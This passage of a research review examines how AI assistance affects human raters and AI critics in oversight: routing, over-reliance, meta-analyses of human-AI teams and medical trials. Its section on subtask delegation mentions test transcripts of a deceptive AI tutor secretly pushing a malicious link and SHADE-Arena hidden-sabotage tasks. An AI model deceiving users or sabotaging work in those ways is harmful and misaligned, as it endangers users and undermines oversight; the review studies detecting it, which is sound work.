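Routing did slightly worse than Sonnet alone when Shi and colleagues tested it on preferences, the relevant case for training. Across 412 pairs of replies, Sonnet picked the one the user had preferred 53.4% of the time, people 46.1%, and the routing rules with unassisted people between 52.4% and 53.2%. One of the predictors trained on Qwen's internal activity beat both Qwen and the people, but it scored 48.3%, below the 50% expected from chance.

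The errors followed a pattern that a better router might use. When the two replies were nearly identical, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 42 pairs, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 25. On the other pairs, Sonnet led by 75 to 28. Sending only the near-identical pairs to people would have given 17 more correct answers, raising accuracy from 53.4% to about 57.5%. People also beat Gemini on near-identical pairs, by 38 to 25.

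This would be a much larger gain than the one from confidence routing, but a pattern like this can appear by chance when one looks through enough results. Even if people and Sonnet were equally good on near-identical pairs, a split as uneven as 42 to 25 would occur about one time in 20. The researchers would need to test the rule on new pairs, ideally with raters who can see the whole conversation.

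It's therefore hard to say how few human preferences a developer would need. People had to judge only 14.6% of the sentences in the fact-checking study, but that task had checkable answers and the AI's uncertainty helped predict its errors. None of the three teams trained a reward model or a policy on the routed labels. Comparing policies trained on all-AI, all-human and routed labels could lead to a different conclusion than comparing the accuracy of the labels.

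Consistent mistakes do more harm in training than scattered ones. An AI rater's mistakes are more likely to be consistent where its verdicts stay the same from run to run. If humans see only the cases the AI is unsure of, they therefore correct the less harmful mistakes and leave the more harmful ones in the training data.

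## What happens when the human sees the AI's output

In routing, people and the AI judge separately and a rule picks one of the two answers. A rater who works with a critic reads the AI's output before judging. The output can reveal a fault the rater would have missed, but it can also lead the rater to abandon a correct judgement. In the largest of the three recent studies, people who saw a model's suggested answers were about as accurate overall as people who saw nothing, but they corrected the model's mistakes little more than half as often.

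### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

Shi and colleagues divide human accuracy into two parts:

- q₁ is the share of items that people get right among those the AI gets right.
- q₀ is the share of items that people get right among those the AI gets wrong.

If A is the AI's accuracy, then

human accuracy = q₁A + q₀(1 − A)

Someone who always copies the AI has q₁ = 100% and q₀ = 0. Subtracting A from both sides gives the marginal value of a human whose verdict is final:

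V = q₀(1 − A) − (1 − q₁)A

A human who sees the AI's answers can correct wrong ones, but can also change right ones to wrong. The human adds value by correcting more answers than they spoil.

Seeing the AI's answer usually raises q₁, because the AI is right on those items. If it also lowers q₀, the effect on overall accuracy depends on A. A 1-point rise in q₁ offsets a fall of almost 2 points in q₀ when the AI is right 65% of the time, and a fall of 9 points when it is right 90% of the time. Raters who see a strong AI's answers can therefore become more accurate overall while they stop noticing most of its mistakes.

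### Three suggested answers

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, called Top-N, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three likely answers with a short rationale for each, and the rater chose the final answer. Sonnet alone scored 65.3% on the full set of items. The table compares committees of three raters with and without the suggestions. The values of q₁, and the last three figures for assisted raters, follow from the study's other numbers.

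| | Unassisted | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was right (q₁) | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (q₀) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Ceiling with a perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The rise in q₁ added 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the fall in q₀ took away 5.6, so the suggestions changed the overall score by less than a point. They matter more to a developer who plans to route between human and AI answers. That developer already has Sonnet's right answers and needs people to correct the wrong ones, and the suggestions removed over two-fifths of those corrections.

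The effect varied greatly by task. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine should treat groups differently, but fell by 26.3 points on the FACTS Search questions. Part of that fall is probably due to bad advice, because the assistant could not search the web. Sonnet could search when it answered the questions by itself, and "where Sonnet was wrong" refers to those separate answers. On detailed instructions for unsafe household-robot tasks, where people had been especially good at catching Sonnet's mistakes, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

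Offering alternatives rarely helped raters notice when the AI's top answer was wrong, though that was the purpose. When the top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether a message was deceptive, and 16% of the time when predicting which reply a user preferred. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

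The researchers shuffled Sonnet's suggestions and hid its confidence so that the raters wouldn't know which answer it favoured. But the raters may have worked it out from the rationales, if Sonnet argued better for the answer it believed.

### Help with parts of a question

The other method, iterative subtask delegation, splits a question into smaller ones. Gemini 3 Flash answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the raters, who could also edit its answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final response for the raters to review.

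Committees that saw Gemini's output were right on 64.5% of items, up from 62.5% without it. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the items that Gemini got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. The opportunity, meaning the share of all items that the committees got right and Gemini got wrong, therefore shrank from 13.2% to about 8%.

On the test items, these assisted committees scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unassisted committees. The lead over Gemini was statistically significant. This small case of complementarity shows that a falling q₀ doesn't always make the team worse. If the rater's verdict is final, spoiling fewer right answers can outweigh correcting fewer wrong ones. But Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on the same items, so a developer could have done at least as well by switching models.

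The intended division of labour mostly didn't happen. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters mainly reviewed Gemini's answers, much as OpenAI's contractors reviewed CriticGPT's pre-filled comments.

When Shi and colleagues put individual raters' answers through a confidence router, most of the gains from both kinds of assistance disappeared, because the router was already using the AI on 60% to 70% of items. Sonnet's suggestions still did harm. On the items Sonnet got wrong, routing with raters who saw its suggestions was 7.2 points less accurate than routing with unassisted raters. With subtask assistance, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

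The researchers ran these conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, not as a randomised experiment, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The robot tasks had only 11 unassisted raters, compared with 21 who saw suggestions and 43 who worked on subtasks, so a few unusually careful people could have made the unassisted group look good. Suggestions and subtasks each lowered q₀ by about 15 points, but these results don't independently confirm each other because the researchers compared both with the same unassisted answers.

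Small differences in data collection can also reverse this kind of result. At one stage, the unassisted FACTS Search questions had about seven ratings each, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

### When people have little to lose

Xu and colleagues tried earlier versions of both methods on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, raised their accuracy by almost ten points, to just above the model's.

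| | Questions | Unassisted | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5-mini wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right, which is statistically significant, and 5.3 points when it was wrong, which is not (p = 0.213). About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from people accepting the model's right answers.

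Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. When the model's main answer was wrong, raters still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, usually because the second suggestion was correct, compared with 28.9% of the cases where they rejected both. But raters who rejected both may have known more to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. Average accuracy on the model's errors fell in the later study but not in this one.

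The difference may be that these raters had few correct answers for bad advice to overturn. Without assistance, people were right on only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% for the committees in the later study.

On 15 of the 191 questions, however, the unassisted majority was right but the assisted majority was wrong, and neither suggestion was right. Several of these were tedious puzzles, such as working out whether a long nested logical expression is true. A careful person could solve them, but a suggestion offers a shortcut. Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. With a long story, for example, readers could use a suggested answer to work out what to look for.

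The AI's suggestions also helped people on some transcripts of a possibly deceptive AI assistant. In every such case the assistant was misbehaving, and the suggestion, like a good critique, prompted people to look again at behaviour they would otherwise have thought harmless.

Breaking questions into subtasks produced more extreme results. Accuracy on low-confidence FACTS Search questions rose from 45% to 55%, because people could look up each fact separately. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science questions, though there were only 12 of them, and to zero on all three sets of deception transcripts.

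In one of those transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. It then combined the answers itself, so people never gave an overall verdict. In the later version, raters were told why each subtask mattered and could review the result. On SHADE-Arena, the test for hidden sabotage, committees scored 61.0% without help and 71.7% with this version, the same as Gemini. A critique organised around the wrong question could mislead a rater in the same way, even if every comment in it were true.

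### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's output to show. They split a pool of raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and had them check sentences on which the fact-checking AI had low confidence. One group worked unassisted. The others saw different selections from:

- the AI's web searches and results
- quotations it had selected as evidence
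- its reasoning about each claim in the sentence
- its verdicts
- its confidence

One of these groups saw a debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The main analysis covers the 280 sentences that the researchers had also used for routing. The AI was right 60.5% of the time on these sentences. The 45% in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

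| What raters saw | AI right (q₁) | AI wrong (q₀) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Everything except confidence | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), so the AI's selection of useful passages seems to have mattered.

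Showing everything except the AI's confidence produced the highest accuracy when the AI was right, but it also led people to miss many errors they would otherwise have caught. Over-reliance was significant with this display, with the same display plus confidence, and with only a verdict and confidence. All the groups with AI help had read several warnings that the AI could be misleading.

Showing a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, did not cause a statistically significant drop. These displays may still be unsafe, because the largest drop among them was almost as big as the drop from showing a verdict with confidence, which only just reached significance.

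Quotations may be safer because they can help a rater even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A program had checked that each quotation matched its source word for word, so a rater could trust the wording and still disagree with the AI. Every form of help slowed raters down, and quotations were among the slower forms.

The best display also depends on how accurate the AI is. If q₁ and q₀ stayed as they are in the table, raters would do better with quotations than with the fuller display only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. With a 90%-accurate AI, they would score about 82% with the fuller display and 78% with quotations. Both q₁ and q₀ would probably change on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better where the AI was more confident.

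As the AI improved, a developer who chose a display by raters' accuracy alone would therefore tend to choose one that encourages copying. In the 90% example, raters using either display would be less accurate than the AI.

### What practice changed

Combining quotations with routing gave the best result in the study. Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with quotations shown to take majority votes, which were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing with those votes was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for routing with unassisted votes.

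The quotations may not account for all of the extra 2 points. The unassisted votes came from the first wave of the study, while the quotation votes came later, from a pool that included people who had already practised the task.

In a third wave with the same pool of raters, individual unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of this rise could come from weaker raters dropping out, but the researchers attribute it to practice on their task and on similar ones from other teams. On the low-confidence sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, a slightly larger gain than less experienced raters had got from seeing quotations.

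Quotations no longer helped significantly, adding only 0.2 points to the accuracy of routing. The fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

Practised raters had presumably become better at finding evidence themselves, so they gained less from the AI's research. They also had more to lose from its conclusions. If raters adopt the AI's verdict on a random fraction f of sentences, their accuracy changes by

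f × (AI accuracy − their own accuracy)

If raters copied a random fifth of the verdicts of an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, a 67.3%-accurate rater would lose 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and a 74.1%-accurate rater would lose 2.7. Real raters don't copy at random, but the comparison shows how the same display could go from useless to harmful with more accurate raters, even if the AI doesn't change.

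A company might test a critic on new contractors, find that it helps, and keep using it after the contractors no longer need it. The critic will usually improve too, which makes it more useful, so the company can only tell whether it still helps by continuing to compare assisted raters with unassisted ones of the same experience.

### Paying more, arguing both sides and judging first

If raters follow an AI because checking is hard work, paying them for accuracy should help. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their answers right. With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The bonus seems to have made people work harder on difficult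 sentences without making them more sceptical of the AI.

Showing raters both sides of the argument prevented measurable over-reliance, but it also kept them from benefiting when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted score, although the difference could be chance. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other display, so many raters may have ignored them. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for a given side. The result is therefore a poor reason to give up on debate, but it suggests that adding a defence of the answer to every critique could waste raters' time.

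Making the AI's work easier to follow has a similar trade-off. A literature survey by Jain and colleagues describes a 2025 experiment in which He and colleagues showed people an AI's decision process in several transparent steps. This can reduce blind trust, but it may also make people reject good advice.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that "cognitive forcing functions", measures that make people think for themselves, can reduce over-reliance. None of the three recent studies tested having people decide first, but Shi and colleagues recommend trying it, particularly on answers where the AI is confident and wrong.

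If raters judge before they see the AI's output, the developer can keep both their first and final answers, which helps even if raters then follow the AI too often. In the experiment with three suggestions, the ceiling would have stayed at 78.0% instead of falling to 72.4% if the unassisted answers had been kept. The developer would still have to decide which answer to use when a rater changed their mind, which is the routing problem again.

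With a critic, judging first would mean asking raters to list the faults they can find before showing them the critique. This would help when the critic misses a bug, a problem that better-written critiques can't solve. Raters then have no false claim to reject, and they may assume that the rest of the code is fine. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's reviews tended to stay on the lines it had marked. A list made beforehand would preserve whatever raters could have found elsewhere, but making it would bring back most of the work that the critic was meant to save.

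### Critiques that show instead of tell

A critique gives reasons to think an answer is flawed, so it is closer to the displays that caused over-reliance than to a list of quotations. None of the three studies tested such critiques, but one case from Shi and colleagues comes close.

Raters had to predict which of two replies about the harmful effects of music a user had preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled something in a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters correctly chose that reply. In the subtask condition, Gemini had already labeled the ending a "hallucinated or irrelevant reference", and all three raters accepted this and chose the other reply. They couldn't check the criticism because the study had left out the earlier conversation, in which the user may well have mentioned the film.

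This example shows how a false criticism can look well founded to someone who has the same incomplete information as the critic. Asking people to read more carefully wouldn't have helped, but showing them the missing conversation might have. The researchers picked the example because assistance had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The fact-checking result suggests that critiques should consist mainly of things a rater can check. For example, when CriticGPT commented on the function that was supposed to open only files inside /safedir, it could have supplied a test showing that the function also opened a file in /safedir2. The rater would see what the code did and decide whether that was a serious fault. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that, as models get further ahead of people, assistance may need to supply evidence and tests for answers that people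 couldn't have produced themselves.

This format would also expose weak comments. CriticGPT's criticism that the function could only read files, when nobody had asked for it to write them, would have no failing test to support it. But the critic would still choose which tests to show, and a rater who saw only failures could judge a mostly correct answer too harshly. Some real faults, such as a misleading explanation or a gap in a proof, also have no simple test. The rater then has to follow the critic's reasoning, and in the fact-checking experiment, the display that showed reasoning with a verdict was among those that made people miss the most errors.

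## How the team's advantage changes as AI overtakes the human

AI critics will probably be better next year, while human raters will be about as good as they are now. In published experiments, people who make the final decision tend to improve on the results of an AI weaker than they are and worsen the results of a stronger one. That doesn't establish what happens as AI improves at a single task, because the weak and strong AIs were mostly tested on different tasks. The closest thing to a repeated task is in medicine, where doctors with AI have recently scored below the AI alone, though how far below depended a lot on how they worked with it.

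### Weaker and stronger AI partners

Vaccaro and colleagues searched through 5,126 papers and took 370 effect sizes from 74 of them. They split the results by whether the AI or the person was better alone. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Comparison | All experiments (370) | AI better alone (249) | Human better alone (121) |
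|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Team against AI alone (V) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

Across all the experiments, V is positive on average, but the interval includes zero. That average combines a very large gain in experiments where people alone did better than the AI alone with a clear loss in those where the AI alone did better.

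The first row shows the opposite trend. AI helped people more when it was the stronger partner, but in those cases the team did worse than the AI alone. A developer who measured only how much a critic improved raters' accuracy could see that improvement grow from one model to the next while V fell below zero.

### Averaging explains only half of the pattern

A team that blends two unequal judges will end up somewhere between them. Suppose a person adopts the AI's verdict on a random half of the items and keeps their own on the rest:

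- Person 70% right, AI 90% right: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80%, which is 10 points below the AI.
- Person 90% right, AI 70% right: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%, which is 10 points below the person.

The losses beside a stronger AI are therefore unsurprising, since people could cause them just by choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's, without being biased or careless. Random choice would also produce a loss when the person is stronger, but the experiments found a gain in that case. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a team that simply averaged could not beat both partners. In the experiments where people alone outperformed the AI, they must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

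The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That would fit the bird-image and hotel-review results, where people improved on the AI only at the task they were better at. It remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compares overall scores and doesn't measure how well people decided when to trust the AI.

If the explanation is right, part of the problem is who makes the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made it after seeing the AI's output. When the AI is stronger, the partner who is worse at the task decides.

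Only three of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe each:

| Experiment | How they divided the work | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and passed on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Physical therapists gave feedback on the features the AI used, and the AI then made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
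| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

In the first two experiments, the AI alone did better than people alone, and the team beat the AI by 9 and 6 points. Neither experiment had a person make the final decision on every item. In the summary-writing experiment, by contrast, people wrote better than the AI, but they did slightly worse when they started from its draft than when they started from scratch.

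Three experiments are too few to establish a rule, and their pooled effect (0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87) is compatible with a loss. But they show that a stronger AI doesn't always make the human's contribution negative.

### Why the split is not a forecast

The meta-analysis sorted experiments by whether the human or the AI was better, and AI strength was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect teamwork. For example, teams working with numerical data fell far short of the better partner (−1.08), while teams working with images roughly matched it (0.07). If people find it unusually hard to combine their judgement with an AI's on numerical problems, and AI is also better at those problems, the two groups would differ in team performance even if the AI's strength did no harm.

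The results by year don't show teams getting worse as AI improved either:

| Year of publication | Team against the better of the two | Team against AI alone (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 0.11 | 0.67 |

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. This might mean that researchers had learned to build better teams, and Vaccaro and colleagues see potential signs of progress.

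The second column suggests a more mundane explanation. The later experiments probably included more tasks on which people had a large lead, which would make their teams look better whatever the researchers did. When the AI is the better partner, the two columns measure the same thing, so any gap between them must come from experiments in which people were better. That gap was about 0.35 in 2020 and 2021, then 0.81 in 2022 and 0.56 in 2023.

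Most of the AI systems in these experiments were also older ones, such as image classifiers. A system that can explain its answers, respond to questions and write a critique might be a better partner or a more misleading one.

### The same test with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their first collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

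The second result is lower than the −0.23 from the older studies, but the intervals overlap heavily, and leaving out eight unusual experiments raises the second result to −0.20. Generative AI therefore hasn't solved the problem, and the evidence that it has made the problem worse is weak.

Few experiments allow the comparison, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a score for the AI alone. The other effect sizes measure only augmentation. *AutoAnalysis* also finds that AI helped people more when it was the stronger partner, as before, and that teams with some division of labour came closer to beating both partners (p = 0.031). The researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so the result about division of labour is tentative and worth checking in an experiment.

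The results call for caution because, unusually, AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. The second AI found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked, but two models can make the same mistake.

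Feedback may matter most when the AI explains itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that, in the older studies, AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also learned whether they had been right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Raters who work with a critic for months could learn its habits if someone tells them which of its criticisms were false.

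### An early success with a weak assistant

An ideal test of the effect of better AI would keep the people and the task fixed and change only the model. Nobody has run such a test for long, but a few lines of research come close enough to compare.

An early result was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering questions from two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, and QuALITY asks about long texts, which participants had to work through under a time limit. On both tests, people using the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

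This was complementarity, achieved with only a chat window. The researchers had chosen tasks on which unaided people and the AI both failed but specialists succeeded. People who couldn't answer a question could still judge some of what the AI said about it, and the AI made enough mistakes for that judgement to be very useful.

Later studies with much stronger models have found smaller gains or none. People who saw suggestions from GPT-5-mini barely outperformed it, and those who saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than it did alone. The tasks and the form of help also differed, so these results don't prove that better AI eliminated the gain. But they do mean that the 2022 result is no longer good evidence of how much a rater adds to a current model.

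### Doctors editing a model's answers

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, compares two generations of models on the same kind of work. It contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations, and a model grades each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors in September 2024 could improve the replies of then-current models by editing them, and doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lowest.

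So V was positive even though the AI was better than the unaided doctors. This goes against the overall pattern in the meta-analysis, but it fits the more favourable results for tasks that involve writing. An editor can add a missing warning or correct a dose without writing a better reply from scratch.

By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors without anyone editing the models' replies. The Decoder doesn't give a score for doctors who edited those newer replies, so its figures don't show how V changed. The room for improvement had shrunk in one respect, since o3 scored 0.60 on the benchmark, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A doctor who could find an omission in most of the older replies would have had to look harder for one in o3's.

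OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, so the test may favour the AI. The test also can't measure everything an editor contributes. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors revising AI-written answers to patients' questions, found that a central part of the work was adapting generic answers to local practice and terms and to patients' expectations. Improving a general model doesn't automatically give it information about how a particular clinic works. If that information affects the quality of an answer, doctors may keep contributing it long after the model has overtaken them on medical facts.

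### Same cases, different way of working

Two trials of diagnosis used the same patient cases and scoring, and each used a version of GPT-4. They differed mainly in how doctors worked with the AI.

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 however they liked, in addition to their usual reference sources. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, even though it scored 92% by itself.

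The trial didn't test why. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, removed some of those obstacles. Their 70 doctors pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which produced its own list of diagnoses. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other answered first and then received the AI's opinion and a summary of where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed.

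| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% | −5 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the doctors worked in a more structured way. The remaining gaps to the AI alone were within the noise, partly because the AI's score rests on only 30 answers (the paper's abstract gives it as 90%, which would make V −5 and −8). Neither workflow gave the doctors a measurable lead over the AI, so on these cases a good design mainly kept them from making the AI's answers worse.

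Having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis, a standard remedy for over-reliance, did not help here. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference. When the AI is right far more often than the person, a method that encourages people to stand by their first answer can cause more errors than it prevents.

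In the doctor-first design, doctors pasted their own answers in with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A critic that knows what the rater thinks could similarly lose some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

### What dermatologists kept and what they gave up

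In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, looked at an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and only one got worse.

The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right on 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians therefore gained almost 12 points from the AI and still finished about 5 points below it:

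| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

The physicians had the right answer on 48 of the AI's 92 mistakes, so a perfect chooser between their answers would have scored 94.0%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians were still right on 31 of those 48, but they ended up wrong on 67 decisions that the AI got right. In 61 of these 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one. V is therefore (31 − 67)/736, or −4.9 points.

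A stronger AI would make that balance harder to reverse. The AI in this experiment ran on Llama 4 Scout. When Chanda and colleagues ran the same system on GPT-5, it got 93.0% right on 2,207 questions from the collection that supplied the physicians' questions. Suppose physicians had handled its answers exactly as they handled Llama's, correcting 34% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones:

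V = 0.34 × 7.0 − 0.10 × 93.0 ≈ −7 points

The calculation assumes the physicians behave the same way with each model, so they add less only because a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. For the team to do as well as the GPT-5 version alone, the physicians would have to leave about 97.5% of its right answers intact, compared with about 95% for the Llama version. In the experiment, they left just under 90% intact.

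Physicians would probably defer more to a system they knew to be better, which would bring V closer to zero. They could also end up correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes. They kept a right answer 23 times out of 25 when the AI's sources looked irrelevant, but only 8 times out of 23 when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake. A stronger AI may make fewer mistakes backed by irrelevant-looking sources.

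### What the score leaves out

The largest recent gain for assisted doctors depends heavily on how the study measured quality. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 invented patients. An automatic grader then compared each plan with published clinical guidance. The physicians' initial plans met the guidance in 50.5% of cases, which rose to 70.0% after they saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. On cases that would normally go to a specialist, the share doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%.

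The assisted physicians probably still performed worse than the AI. The weakest of seven Gemini models, without web search, met the guidance on 71.6% of a larger set of cases from the same pool, and the physicians had advice from a stronger model that could search. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of cases differ.

But the grading penalised omissions more heavily than extra tests or referrals. A model can easily list every test in the textbook, while a doctor writes short notes and considers what the patient and the clinic can afford. The physicians often took only part of the AI's advice. In one case, the AI suggested starting thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the physician rejected the suggestion. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite one study in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors, at a higher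 projected cost, and another in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's.

Like CriticGPT's contractors, the physicians contributed partly by leaving things out. A measure that mostly counts omissions reflects little of this contribution, so V can look negative on completeness even when people are improving the plan in another respect. But nobody has shown that the benefit of the physicians' cuts outweighed the value of what they removed.

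Better scores may not lead to better results for patients either. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a randomised primary care trial in which an AI system improved doctors' records and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of treatments that failed within 14 days.

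## When the critic is as capable as the policy

A critic as capable as the policy finds more of the policy's faults than a weaker critic would, which leaves fewer for a human rater to find. But such a critic is often a version of the same model, or a model built in much the same way, so it may overlook the same faults that the policy failed to avoid. A human rater can still help by catching the faults that the critic misses.

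With a better critic, human raters will tend to find fewer faults that it missed, though each one may matter more.

### Larger critics miss fewer bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, using from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute to all of it. The larger critics missed fewer planted bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT models also improved with size, but they missed substantially more bugs than the trained critics. Extrapolating from the ChatGPT results, the researchers estimated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the full-sized critic, even when the critic didn't use the search that lengthened its critiques.

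A developer can therefore improve a critic a lot without waiting for a bigger model. The figure of 30 is rough, since it comes from extending a curve past the largest model tested. It also applies only to planted bugs, which made up most of the critic's training data. Training improved the critic on average, but it did less well on ChatGPT's natural mistakes than on planted bugs, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

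The bugs also stayed the same as the critics grew stronger. In practice the policy improves too, and Saunders and colleagues reported that stronger models' errors are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the writer's and the checker's capability separately and also found that the writer's capability determines how easy its errors are to detect.

Even a fixed set of software tests can miss a larger share of errors when the model being tested is stronger. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how many of the wrong programs written by 17 models passed the standard tests on short programming tasks. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because GPT-4o's wrong programs were closer to being right.

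### One critique against many attempts

Size isn't the only way for a policy to get ahead of its critic. McAleese and colleagues ran an experiment on competition programming problems that ChatGPT could rarely solve:

1. They sampled a large number of solutions to each problem and used a test suite to find ones that passed and ones that failed.
2. They paired a passing solution with a failing one.
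3. They took one critique of each solution from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search.
4. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution, with or without the critiques. They couldn't run the code.

The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for help.

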